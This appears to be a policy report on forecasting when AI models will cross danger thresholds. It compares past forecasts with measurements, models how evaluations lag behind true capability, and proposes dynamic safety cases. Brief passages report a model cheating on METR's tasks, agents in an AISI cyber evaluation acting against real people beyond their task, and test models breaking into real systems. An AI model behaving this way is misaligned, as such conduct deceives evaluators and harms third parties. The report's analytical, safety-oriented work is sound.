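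Tadepalli estimates from past trends 1.07 doublings for AI labour (interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for the upper limit on research (interval 0.60 to 8.22). Acceleration sustained itself in 49% of the simulations. The result depends most on how quickly AI becomes more efficient, which is the input for which existing estimates vary most.

METR's time horizons do not yet show whether the industry-wide trend has broken a second time. The 3.6-month doubling time reported in November 2026 is within the range of METR's January estimates, but it could be an average that includes slower months before a recent acceleration.

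A developer can work out what each possibility would do to its expiry date. Suppose a threshold is four doublings away and the current doubling time is 3.6 months:

| What happens after six months | Total time to the threshold |
|---|---|
| The pace stays the same | 14.4 months |
| The pace halves | 22.8 months |
| The pace doubles | 10.2 months |
| The horizon jumps fourfold, then grows at the old pace | 7.2 months |

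With a threshold this close, a fourfold jump brings the date forward more than a doubling of the pace does. A slowdown would give the developer another eight months, but because measurements can be off by a factor of two, confirming that one had begun could take most of a year or longer. If the developer delayed its safeguards in the hope of a slowdown, models could cross the threshold before it learned that it was wrong.

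## How past forecasts compared with later measurements

Since 2025, several forecasters have published predictions for specific dates that can now be compared with measurements. Most of their central predictions of time horizons were too low, by about four to eight months of progress. Some other predictions were too high, including one about how much AI would help beginners in a biology laboratory.

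### Scoring a forecast

The error of a time-horizon forecast, in doublings, is:

error = log₂(measured / predicted)

If a forecaster predicts a 10-hour horizon, a measurement of 20 hours gives an error of +1, and a measurement of 5 hours gives an error of −1. Positive errors are the dangerous ones for an inability claim, because models reach the threshold sooner than the developer expects.

Multiplying the error by the doubling time converts it to months. The conversions here use a doubling time of 4.2 months (129 days), the estimate for leading models since 2023 in *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026).

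A forecaster can go wrong by starting from the wrong horizon or by assuming the wrong pace. Suppose the forecast uses a starting horizon H₀ and a doubling time d, but the correct values are H₀′ and d′. After T months the error is:

log₂(H₀′/H₀) + T·(1/d′ − 1/d)

An error in the starting point stays the same size over time, while an error in the assumed growth rate adds to the gap every month. If a forecaster assumes a doubling time of seven months when the true figure is four, the forecast will be 0.6 doublings too low after six months and 1.3 too low after a year.

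This score doesn't reflect mistakes about the danger threshold, because a forecaster can predict a test result exactly and still be wrong about how dangerous a model with that result is. Finding such a mistake requires measuring the harm itself or something close to it.

The measurements are uncertain too. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. For 80% horizons, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that the published values should perhaps be 20% higher, and does not rule out their being 50% higher, which is 0.6 doublings. A forecast that was too low can also look accurate if METR did not measure the best model.

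### Forecasts of the time horizon

At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research saw reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress that year. Greenblatt reassessed them in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Redwood Research, 2025), after GPT-5 came out in August. Very fast progress might have meant a 50% horizon of 8 hours by then, but GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes, which is 1.8 doublings, or about eight months, short. The 8-hour figure was a fast scenario, not a central forecast, though Greenblatt had also expected somewhat more progress in software engineering than occurred.

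Greenblatt then predicted a doubling time of about 170 days for the next two years, longer than the 135 days Greenblatt had calculated for 2025 so far, because OpenAI's o3 might have been a one-time jump. Greenblatt also lowered the estimated probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%.

A blog post from the same year, Forecasting AI Futures' *AI and Biological Risk*, started from the same measurement of GPT-5 but assumed the horizon would keep doubling every four months. It predicted an 8-hour horizon by about April 2026. People on a forecasting platform gave this a 69% chance of happening by August. Opus 4.6 passed 8 hours in February.

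On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest measured horizon at the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 then had the longest, at about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to a median of 24 hours because progress might have sped up, and gave a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours.

Opus 4.6 came out about three weeks later. A steady path from 5 hours in late November 2025 to 24 hours at the end of 2026 would have reached only 6.7 hours by then. The interval for Opus 4.6 includes 6.7 hours, so the headline measurement was consistent with the forecast. But of the 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. In March, Cotra guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

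The latest figure is about 40 hours (a working week) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The table compares the three forecasts with the measurements for Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra.

| Forecast | Predicted for February 2026 | Error (measured: 12 hours) | Predicted for September 2026 | Error (measured: about 40 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's horizon, doubling every 4 months | 6.5 hours | +0.9 | 21 hours | +0.9 |
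| GPT-5's horizon, doubling every 170 days | 4.8 hours | +1.3 | 11 hours | +1.8 |
| Steady path to Cotra's 24 hours | 6.7 hours | +0.8 | 15 hours | +1.4 |

The four-month forecast's error stayed constant, which is consistent with a correct pace and a wrong starting point. When METR re-measured GPT-5 on its newer tasks, the model's horizon rose by 55%, or 0.6 doublings, which accounts for most of the 0.9-doubling error. Greenblatt's forecast had the same wrong starting point, but its error grew because its pace was also too slow.

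Cotra started from a more recent model, so a wrong starting point explains little of that error. The error could be due to faster growth, or to a jump with Opus 4.6 followed by somewhat faster growth. The two measurements are too imprecise to distinguish these explanations, especially since METR changed its tasks again before measuring GPT-6 Astra.

GPT-6 Astra reached the top of Cotra's range almost four months before the end of the year. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will be a little over 80 hours at the end of December. The January median would then be about 1.8 doublings too low, and the March guess of more than 100 hours would be slightly too high.

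A forecaster who already has other test results for a model can estimate its time horizon more accurately. In *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, Donahue (2026) estimated a 16-hour horizon for Claude Mythos before METR had measured it, using the relation between general capability scores and time horizons in earlier models. The highest estimate in METR's data, as reported by Malo and colleagues, is 17.4 hours, for a model released in April 2026. If that model is Mythos, the error is only +0.1, although METR's measurements are unreliable above 16 hours. Donahue didn't have to predict how fast models would improve, so a wrong prediction of that pace could not affect the estimate.

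### An old trend tested on newer models

Forecasters can also test a method by applying it only to older data and comparing its predictions with later measurements. Malo and colleagues fitted an exponential trend to the leading models of 2023 and 2024, then compared it with eight leading models released later. All eight had longer 50% horizons than the trend predicted. The median ratio of measured to predicted horizon was 3.6, an error of +1.8 doublings, or about eight months.

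This test used METR's Time Horizon 1.1 measurements throughout, so a change of tasks between the forecast and the outcome cannot explain the error. The likely causes are a faster pace of improvement and the jump in capability that came with reasoning models. All eight models were above the trend, but these results are not independent, because one lasting jump in capability would put every later model above it. If they were independent and each model had an even chance of being above the trend, the probability of this result would be 1 in 256.

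Malo and colleagues also extended two trends from data ending in April 2026. The trend since 2023 reached a 40-hour horizon around December 2026, and the trend since 2019 reached it in November 2027. GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026, about three months before the first date and 14 months before the second. A developer relying on the longer trend would have set its expiry date more than a year too late.

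### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI progress up to the end of 2027 and includes many predictions with numbers and dates. In February 2026, the group graded its predictions for 2025 and estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). At that pace, actual progress fell about three months behind the scenario over roughly nine months.

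The grade depends on how the predictions are combined. The 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors prefer to average by category, because seven of the 15 concern computing power. Informal grades from readers are a little higher than 65%. One reader would have guessed 75% to 80%, and another posted an estimate of 70% from ChatGPT.

The scenario was furthest off on SWE-bench Verified. It predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion.

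Measured progress on METR's 80% time horizon was either 104% or 66% of the predicted pace, depending on which prediction is used. The 104% figure uses a central trajectory from the forecasters' model, while the 66% figure uses the curve they originally published, which contained an error and showed faster progress than the model implied.

The scenario also overestimated how much AI was speeding up AI research. The AI Futures Project (2026) explained in a reply to a reader that its estimate for early 2025 was too high because METR had not yet published its trial in which AI tools slowed experienced developers down. By the end of 2025, the speed-up was about the level assumed for the start of the year. Much of the error therefore came from the starting estimate, although it appears in the grade as slow progress.

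The scenario's central trajectory reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, at the end of 2026. METR's 80% horizons for leading models have been four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, which would put GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon at 7 to 10 hours. The horizon would have to double at least three and a half times between September and the end of December to reach 120 hours, so the scenario is probably too fast for 2026 as well.

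### Forecasts of benchmark scores

The AI Digest, a project that explains AI progress to the public, asked 421 people around the beginning of 2025 to predict the best scores at the end of the year. Most had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results:

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
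|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security challenges) | 62% | 82% |

The largest miss was on the benchmark closest to a dangerous capability. Epoch AI suggests two reasons, based on the few dozen explanations that forecasters gave for their answers. Some forecasters did not extend the existing trend and reasoned only that the benchmark was hard. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high cyber scores because this would bring more scrutiny.

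The forecasters also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its official risk levels. They gave a 60% chance that it would raise the level for cybersecurity from Low to Medium, 65% for model autonomy, and only 30% that it would raise chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from Medium to High. All three increases happened. One such result does not prove a 30% forecast wrong, but many of the forecasters had argued that models would not give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons, and OpenAI began to treat its models as though they might.

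### Two opposite errors in biology

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to TIME. One question was about the Virology Capabilities Test, a test of how to fix problems with laboratory experiments on viruses. The question's threshold was the highest score among five teams of virologists.

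Most participants expected AI to match the best team's score after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, two months after the survey closed. The median forecast was therefore more than five years too late.

The forecasters probably misjudged the starting point more than the pace. They did not know that SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, was testing models on virology skills. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, models began to outscore individual virologists in February 2024, ten months before the survey began. Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their own specialities. o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered. A later OpenAI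 model scored 52.0% before its release, and SecureBio found that it outperformed every expert who had taken the test.

A trial of practical skill had the opposite result. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks that resemble steps in reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use AI models from mid-2025. Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many novices would complete all three tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, give the median forecasts:

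| Group | With internet only | With internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecast of the success rate for novices with AI was about five times the actual rate. If the groups were equal in size, about five people succeeded without AI and about four with it. These numbers are too small to rule out a moderate benefit from AI, but a success rate of 27% would have meant about 20 successes.

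Together, the two results suggest that the virology team's score was the wrong threshold. In the first survey, the median expert thought that a model matching that score would raise the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths from 0.3% to 1.5%. A developer that had used the score as its threshold would have had to drop its inability claim in April 2025. In the trial, models from around that time gave novices no measurable help with the practical work. The trial did not test whether the models could help people who already had laboratory skills, so the claim might still have been false for those users.

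### The forecasts in one table

Positive errors mean models were more capable than predicted. Earlier sections describe the forecasts in the last three rows, which come from METR, AISI and Apollo Research.

| Forecast | Predicted | Measured | Error | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research (Greenblatt), fast scenario | 8 hours by August 2025 | 2.3 hours | −1.8 doublings (8 months) | Pace |
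| Redwood Research (Greenblatt), August 2025 | 11 hours by September 2026 | About 40 hours | +1.8 doublings (8 months) | Pace and starting point |
| Forecasting AI Futures, 2025 | 21 hours by September 2026 | About 40 hours | +0.9 doublings (4 months) | Starting point |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 15 hours by September 2026, 24 by December | About 40 hours in September | +1.4 doublings (6 months) | Pace, or a jump |
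| Donahue, April 2026 | 16 hours for Mythos | About 17 hours | +0.1 doublings | None clear |
| Malo and colleagues, test of the 2023–24 trend | Horizons of eight later models | Typically 3.6 times as long | +1.8 doublings (8 months) | Pace, or a jump |
| AI Futures Project, *AI 2027* | Scenario for 2025 | About 65% of the predicted pace | About 3 months too fast | Pace and starting point |
| Forecasting Research Institute, virology test | After 2030 | April 2025 | More than 5 years too slow | Starting point |
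| Parry and colleagues, novices with AI | 27% succeed | 5.2% | About 5 times too high | Threshold |
| Epoch AI, survey on Cybench | 62% | 82% | 20 points too low | Pace |
| METR, bound for OpenAI's models | At most 20 hours by May 2026 | 6.6 hours at most | Bound held | None clear |
| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber doubling time of at most about 8 months | 4.7 months | Held as a limit, too slow as an estimate | Pace |
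| Apollo Research, February 2025 | SWE-bench Verified 87%, Cybench 66% | 80.9%, 82% | 6 points too high, 16 too low | Mixed |

### Direction of the errors

Most of the forecasts that predicted too much progress date from early 2025 or concern practical effects, such as help for novices or the speed of AI research. The central forecasts of time horizons made since August 2025 predicted too little. At least one practical effect also exceeded its forecast. The AI Digest's forecasters predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have $16 billion in combined annualised revenue at the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

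Forecasters may also give too much weight to the most recent months. Greenblatt began to expect slower progress after a disappointing summer, and *AI 2027* lengthened its timelines during 2025. Progress was then faster than Greenblatt had forecast. After the surprise in February 2026, Cotra went from a median forecast of 24 hours to a guess of more than 100 hours, which may turn out slightly too high.

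A developer can use these errors to set a margin. A forecast made about a year ahead from GPT-5's measured horizon was 0.9 to 1.8 doublings too low, depending on the assumed pace. Moving an expiry date four to eight months earlier would have covered that error, but would have been far too small a margin for the virology test.

### Whether the stated ranges held

Few of these forecasts came with a range. Cotra's range, from the 20th to the 80th percentile, should contain the outcome 60% of the time, and the outcome is already at the upper edge of the range. METR's bound held, but a bound that cautious should nearly always hold.

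The date when the best RE-Bench score reached 1.0 also fell within Apollo Research's very wide forecast interval. The score passed 1.0 by the end of 2025, about a year before the forecast's central date.

Successes like these are weak evidence of good calibration. If a forecaster's 95% ranges contained the outcome only 80% of the time, three independent forecasts would still all succeed about half the time (0.8³ = 51%).

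### Simple trends and expert judgement

The AI Digest survey and Apollo Research's forecasts can be compared fairly directly because both date from around the beginning of 2025 and cover about the same period. They share three benchmarks. Apollo's fitted trends were slightly closer on SWE-bench Verified, with an error of 6 points against the survey's 7, and on Cybench, with an error of 16 points against 20. The survey was much closer on RE-Bench, where its median forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13. Apollo's trend gave 0.73 for January 2026, but that figure assumed a simple agent. These results do not favour either method overall.

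The accuracy of a time-horizon forecast depends on which trend the forecaster extends. Cotra used judgement to adjust the trend since 2019, and the resulting forecast was slightly more accurate than the trend itself. But a four-month doubling time from the same five-hour starting point would have given a September forecast of 25 hours and halved Cotra's error. Recent trends have been the most accurate since 2025 because progress sped up. If progress had slowed, they would have given expiry dates that were too early.

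In biology, experts and superforecasters made the same mistake in forecasting the virology test results, but they had no published trend to use instead of their judgement. In the laboratory trial, superforecasters' predictions were closer than virologists', which may mean that skill at forecasting matters more than knowledge of the field. Parry and colleagues could not draw a firm conclusion because they had only 17 virologists.

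### How few independent tests there are

The table has 13 rows but far fewer independent tests. Most of the time-horizon forecasts depend on METR's tasks and cover overlapping periods. Three of them are compared with the same measurement, GPT-6 Astra's horizon, so if that measurement is twice the true value, all three errors shrink by one doubling. The eight models in Malo and colleagues' test come from the same period of faster progress.

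Together, the software forecasts provide little more than one test of how well people anticipated the acceleration of 2025 and 2026. AISI's cyber measurements add a partly separate test, since they use different tasks but many of the same companies' models. The virology test and the laboratory trial add one each. None of these tests covers a long slowdown, so a developer cannot learn from them how late forecasters would be to notice one.

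## Forecasting compared with direct observation

Forecasts of AI capability have often been wrong by several months, and a few by years. A developer can avoid guessing how fast models will improve by relying on direct observation, which means testing an existing model or recording what people do with it. But observations come later than forecasts, and evaluators can miss a capability that a model has.

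### What each kind of evidence shows

A trend forecast can come a year ahead, but it can be wrong in either direction.

If a model completes an attack under realistic conditions, evaluators don't need a trend to show that it can. A failure is weaker evidence, because the model might have succeeded with better tools or a larger budget, so test results set only a lower bound on capability. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI raised models' computing budgets on simulated attacks and saw no plateau in their performance.

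The lower bound holds only if the test is as hard as the real activity. Two OpenAI models solved AISI's Zero Energy network in every completed run, but AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because it didn't work well on the simulated machines. Zorz adds that the network was entirely on the company's own premises, while most organisations also use cloud services. Direct tests can also overstate capability if a model that lacks the capability passes by cheating.

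Tests can still show progress after the success rate reaches 100%. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours and cost $429 per solution. GPT-6.2 Astra, released about two months later, took 15.4 hours and cost $168, a 61% drop in the cost of the same attack.

The table compares the kinds of evidence by when they arrive and how they usually go wrong.

| Evidence | When it arrives | Usual error |
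|---|---|---|
| Trend forecast | Up to a year or more before the crossing | Recently four to eight months too late for software tasks |
| Developer's own test | After the model exists, usually before release | Poor elicitation hides a capability |
| Outsiders' published test | Around release, or up to several months later | Poor elicitation, and some models go untested |
| Field reports | After attackers have started using the capability | Investigators miss incidents or misjudge AI's part in them |

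### How late the test results are

METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, and it publishes the result only once the model is public. According to its update log, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 about two weeks after release. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and METR added it on 4 February 2026, at least five weeks later. Even a leading model can go unmeasured, as GPT-5.5 did.

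An outsider also has to account for the internal lead, which is the time a developer has a model before releasing it. METR assumed a lead of 60 days for OpenAI. If the result then takes five weeks to appear, the developer has had the measured capability for about 95 days by the time the horizon is published. That is 0.9 doublings at a doubling time of 3.6 months, so if the developer's internal models kept improving at that pace, the newest would have a horizon about 1.8 times as long as the published one.

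Early access shortens the delay, but it can come with conditions. Before GPT-5.6 Sol was released, METR (2026) tested the final model and a version without safeguards under a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR published.

Testing can also stop. In August 2026, AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations to tighten the agents' internet access and add live monitoring. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, during the pause. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most testing.

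AISI published GPT-6 Astra's Zero Energy result on 1 December, 89 days after the release. The pause may not have caused the delay, since the network also took five months to build. But the delay left defenders less time to prepare for open-weight models with the same skills. If AISI's estimate that those models will catch up in four to seven months is right, defenders had only one to four months left when the result was published.

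### A mathematical model of testing

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) works out how far test results can fall behind a model's real capability. It places all dangers on one scale, y, from mild to severe. The true level of danger at time t is y_t, and the evaluators' estimate, ŷ, is the most severe level at which any test has found a danger.

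Each part of the scale has a test sensitivity r(y), which is higher where the evaluators have more or better tests. The model assumes that tests never give false alarms, so the estimate can't exceed the true level. The probability that the estimate is no higher than some level y is:

F(y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to y_t

The integral adds up the sensitivity of all the tests between y and the true level. A larger total makes it less likely that all of those tests miss the danger. If y is the danger threshold y*, the formula gives the chance that models have crossed the threshold without anyone noticing.

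If the sensitivity is a constant k, this chance is exp(−k(y_t − y*)). The estimate then lags the true level by about 1/k on average, a gap that Bova and colleagues call its bias.

In their example, danger is measured on a scale from 0 to 10, and the threshold is 5. The results correspond to a sensitivity of 2 for the strong tests and 0.5 for the weak ones. The table gives the chance that the tests still haven't detected the threshold crossing when the danger reaches 10. The last two columns assume that evaluators have few tests for severe dangers, so sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6.

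| Tests | Same sensitivity throughout | Few tests above level 6 | Few tests above level 6, threshold at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Under 0.01% | 9% | 82% |
| Weak | 8% | 41% | 82% |

Good tests for mild dangers don't help if the threshold is at a level of danger that evaluators barely test. METR's Time Horizon 1.1 tasks have a similar gap, since few are long enough to measure a horizon above 16 hours.

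The model measures delay in units of progress. If one unit is a doubling of the time horizon, which takes 3.6 months, the strong tests are about half a doubling (1.8 months) behind and the weak tests two doublings (7.2 months) behind. Weak tests could therefore be about as late as the recent forecasts were.

Bova and colleagues use the model to study how evaluators should divide a fixed testing budget. If evaluators test only for dangers just beyond what current AI models can do, their estimate of the danger falls further behind over time, because each new set of tests starts from an estimate that was already too low. If they test only around a distant threshold, they can't see AI models approaching it and may cut their testing budget because nothing seems to be happening. They may also miss harms that occur below the threshold. Bova and colleagues recommend spending on both kinds of test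 at every stage. They also warn that evaluators who start late need to spend more in less time for even a moderate chance of detecting the danger.

Competition makes the bias in these forecasts worse. If developers rush to release models and stop paying for new tests, the old tests still work for a while and the estimate looks accurate. The bias then grows suddenly once the models' capabilities exceed what the tests can measure. Developers on a tight schedule may also dismiss a real warning as a false alarm.

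The model is more useful for planning tests than for calculating the chance that a particular test has missed something. Bova and colleagues found it difficult to infer from evaluations published by Apollo Research and METR how sensitive either group's tests were. Real dangers also don't fit on one scale, since an AI model can be good at cyberattacks and poor at laboratory advice. The assumption that tests never give false alarms fails when AI models cheat, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on METR's tasks.

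### Field reports

Reports of real attacks are the latest evidence to arrive, but they don't depend on proxy tasks. In cyber security, they can be compared with the dates of earlier warnings:

| Date | Warning or observation |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | AISI publishes its estimate that cyber time horizons double at least every eight months |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview is the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network |
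| May 2026 | AISI publishes the faster estimate of 4.7 months |
| June 2026 | The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the UK and the US, warns that AI will transform cyber operations within months |
| 22 September 2026 | The press reports record numbers of software patches but no comparable rise in attacks |
| 3 November 2026 | The head of the NCSC, the UK's cyber security agency, warns of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents |
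| 24 November 2026 | The NCSC reports "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September |

The rise began about five months after Mythos Preview's result and three months after the Five Eyes warning. The NCSC announced the rise in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), 8 to 12 weeks after it began.

During those weeks, the field evidence looked reassuring. In September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that attacks had not risen to match the rise in patches. In early November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had still not seen a matching rise in exploitation. Both reports may have been accurate, because AI-assisted attacks can become more common without a large rise in total attacks. But a developer that concluded from them that attackers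 were not using AI more would have been wrong.

The order of events fits the warnings, but it doesn't prove that the forecasts were right or that growing model capability caused the rise in attacks. The attackers mostly weren't using the models that had prompted the warnings. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that they used attack software such as Artex, which lets an AI agent find and exploit weaknesses, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access. The weaknesses were all already known, and the NCSC said the tools didn't let typical attackers do anything they couldn't do before. The spread of this software could therefore explain much of the rise, even if models had not improved since the spring.

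Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that the security company CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that leave more and more decisions to AI agents. One attacker gave an agent only rudimentary instructions for attacking a healthcare organisation in Argentina, and the agent found and exploited a flaw in 90 minutes. A CrowdStrike analyst said that older open models, whose safeguards are easy to get around, worked well enough for many of these groups.

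The reports also give no growth rate that a forecaster could compare with a trend, only a "marked rise". The NCSC says these attacks are noisy, so defenders may notice them more often than quieter attacks by people. After months of warnings, victims may also be quicker to blame AI. Security companies disagree about how large the change is. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, describes a report that some firms are struggling with the number of attacks, but other firms dispute it.

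A forecast of more attacks could also look too pessimistic partly because people acted on the warnings. Software makers issued patches at a record rate after June, which probably prevented some attacks.

The reports do support an older, more specific prediction by the NCSC that AI tools would increase attacks on systems with known, unpatched flaws by 2027. These attacks are now rising, but that doesn't show that models have crossed a threshold for severe harm. The NCSC thinks good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen.

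Developers also have field evidence in their usage records. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that high-risk attackers now stand out for how well they coordinate AI tools rather than for their technical skill. This helps in judging who could do harm with a model. But the records include only people whom Anthropic caught, and no company can see what people do with open models on their own computers.

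Evaluations can produce field evidence by accident. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. These incidents show directly that the models could break into some real systems, but not that they could break into well-defended ones.

### A worked decision

Suppose a forecast gives a 20% chance that a developer's models will cross a danger threshold within six months. Safeguards take four months to build. The developer's test misses the capability 30% of the time when it is present, and never gives a false alarm.

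If the developer tests its best model at the end of the six months and finds nothing, the chance that the model has crossed the threshold is:

(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8) = 0.06 / 0.86 ≈ 7%

The negative result has cut the probability from 20% to 7%. In Barrett and colleagues' seven-component argument, the developer could allow a probability of only about 0.7%. A single test could bring it that low only if it missed the capability less than 3% of the time. Three negative results from the original test would also be enough if the test's errors were independent. They probably aren't, because a token budget that is too small can hide the same capability every time. If one such cause explained all the misses, repeating the test would leave the probability at 7%.

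The result also comes too late to start building. To have safeguards ready by the end of month six, the developer must begin by the end of month two. Suppose the crossing is equally likely at any point in the six months. At the end of month two, there is a 6.7% chance that it has already happened and a 13.3% chance that it will happen in the next four months. A negative test at that point lowers the chance of a crossing by month six only from 20% to 16%:

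(0.067 × 0.3 + 0.133) / (0.067 × 0.3 + 0.133 + 0.8) ≈ 16%

Testing the current model leaves most of the risk in place, because the danger comes mainly from models that don't exist yet.

The next table compares three plans. In the third, the developer tests every month, each test has an independent 30% chance of missing the capability, and work on safeguards starts after the first positive result. The average includes the 80% of cases with no crossing in the six months.

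| When work on safeguards starts | When they are ready | Average time above the threshold without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Now | Month 4 | 0.27 months |
| End of month 2 | Month 6 | 0.6 months |
| After a positive test | About 4.9 months after the crossing | 1.0 month |

Waiting for a positive test before building safeguards leaves the developer unprotected for nearly four times as long as starting now. But starting now means paying for safeguards that have a four-in-five chance of not being needed within six months. With these numbers, starting now is worthwhile if a month without safeguards would cost more than about 1.1 times as much as building them, which is probably true for severe harms.

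The calculation assumes that the dangerous model is already in use when the developer finds out. A developer that tests every model before using it can keep a dangerous one out of use until the safeguards are ready. Waiting for the test then leads to a delayed release instead of a period of danger.

A developer that waits for a positive test before preparing will be too late if preparation takes longer than the time between the test and the first chance of harm. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after warning that the model might have reached the Critical level. A developer that started four months of preparation on the day of such a warning would finish about three months after that release date. Holding back its own model won't make up the time if a rival is about to release a similar one.

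### The case for waiting

Forecasts raise many false alarms. If a developer acts whenever well-calibrated forecasts give a 20% chance of a crossing, four times out of five the crossing will not happen within the forecast period. Repeated false alarms can also make people ignore the next warning.

Restricting models too early can also harm safety. AISI notes that defenders have reported significant advances in using recent models to find vulnerabilities. A British government project that used AI to look for weaknesses in government networks found hundreds of potential problems, some of them critical. Unnecessary restrictions could leave such flaws unfixed for longer.

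The threshold is also open to dispute. METR and Anthropic define dangerous research acceleration differently, so a forecaster can get very different dates from the same trend. People who disagree about the threshold can still agree that a model broke into a simulated network in all 11 runs.

These are good reasons not to ban or withhold a model because of a trend alone, but weaker reasons to ignore the trend. A developer can use a forecast only to decide when to test and when to start preparing safeguards, and still base the release decision on the test results. If the forecast predicts danger too early, the developer runs some tests and finishes some safeguards sooner than necessary.

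A forecast can also improve the tests. In Bova and colleagues' model, evaluators who knew exactly how dangerous the next AI model would be should put all their effort into tests at and just below that level. Real forecasts are too uncertain for that, but evaluators can use them to choose which harder tasks to build next. This matters when a single test environment takes five months to build, longer than the current doubling time.

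How far a developer can follow this approach depends on how much work and disruption the preparation involves. Writing plans and building tests takes relatively little work. Moving a company's research onto more secure computers could slow all its work, so the developer may reasonably want a higher probability before it starts. If a forecast is years too late, like the one for the virology test, a developer relying on it would also schedule the tests too late. Evaluators can guard against this by testing for the most severe capabilities at fixed intervals, even when the trend suggests that models are nowhere near them.

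## Forecasts in safety cases, company frameworks and law

A developer can have a good estimate of when an inability claim will expire and not act on it. Its obligations depend on rules, some of which it wrote itself. Of the main sets of rules, only the EU's code of practice calls for a dated estimate. Google DeepMind uses a safety margin. The current policies of Anthropic and OpenAI require neither, though both companies have acted on forecasts.

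### Dynamic safety cases

A safety case can go out of date. In a dynamic safety case, the developer deals with this by linking each claim to a measured indicator and reviewing the claim on a set date or when the indicator passes a set value.

The table shows what one entry might look like for an imaginary developer.

| Part of the case | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | None of the developer's models, released or internal, can break into a well-defended company network without human help |
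| Indicator | The best internal model's 80% time horizon on cyber tasks, with 50 million tokens per attempt |
| Capability threshold | 40 hours |
| Trend | 4 hours on 1 January 2027, doubling every 4 months |
| Expiry date | February 2028 (median), mid-July 2027 (2.5th percentile) |
| Date to start on safeguards | Mid-March 2027, because they take four months to build |
| Trigger value | 7 hours |
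| Next review | 1 March 2027, then every two months |
| Trend break | A result more than twice or less than half the forecast |

The expiry dates come from the formula for the crossing date, with assumed standard deviations of 0.6 months for the doubling time and half a doubling each for the current horizon and the threshold.

The developer works backwards from 40 hours to find the trigger value. If a model reaches that value just after a test, the developer won't find out for two months, and the safeguards take another four. Those six months are 1.5 doublings. The developer adds one more doubling in case the measurement is too low by a factor of two, so the trigger value is 40 hours divided by 2^2.5, or about 7 hours.

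If the trend holds, the March test should show a horizon of about 5.7 hours. If it shows more than 11, the horizon has grown almost threefold in two months. At that pace it would reach 40 hours less than three months later, before the safeguards were ready. As well as starting to build the safeguards, the developer should then restrict the model, both inside and outside the company, until it has repeated the tests and made a new forecast.

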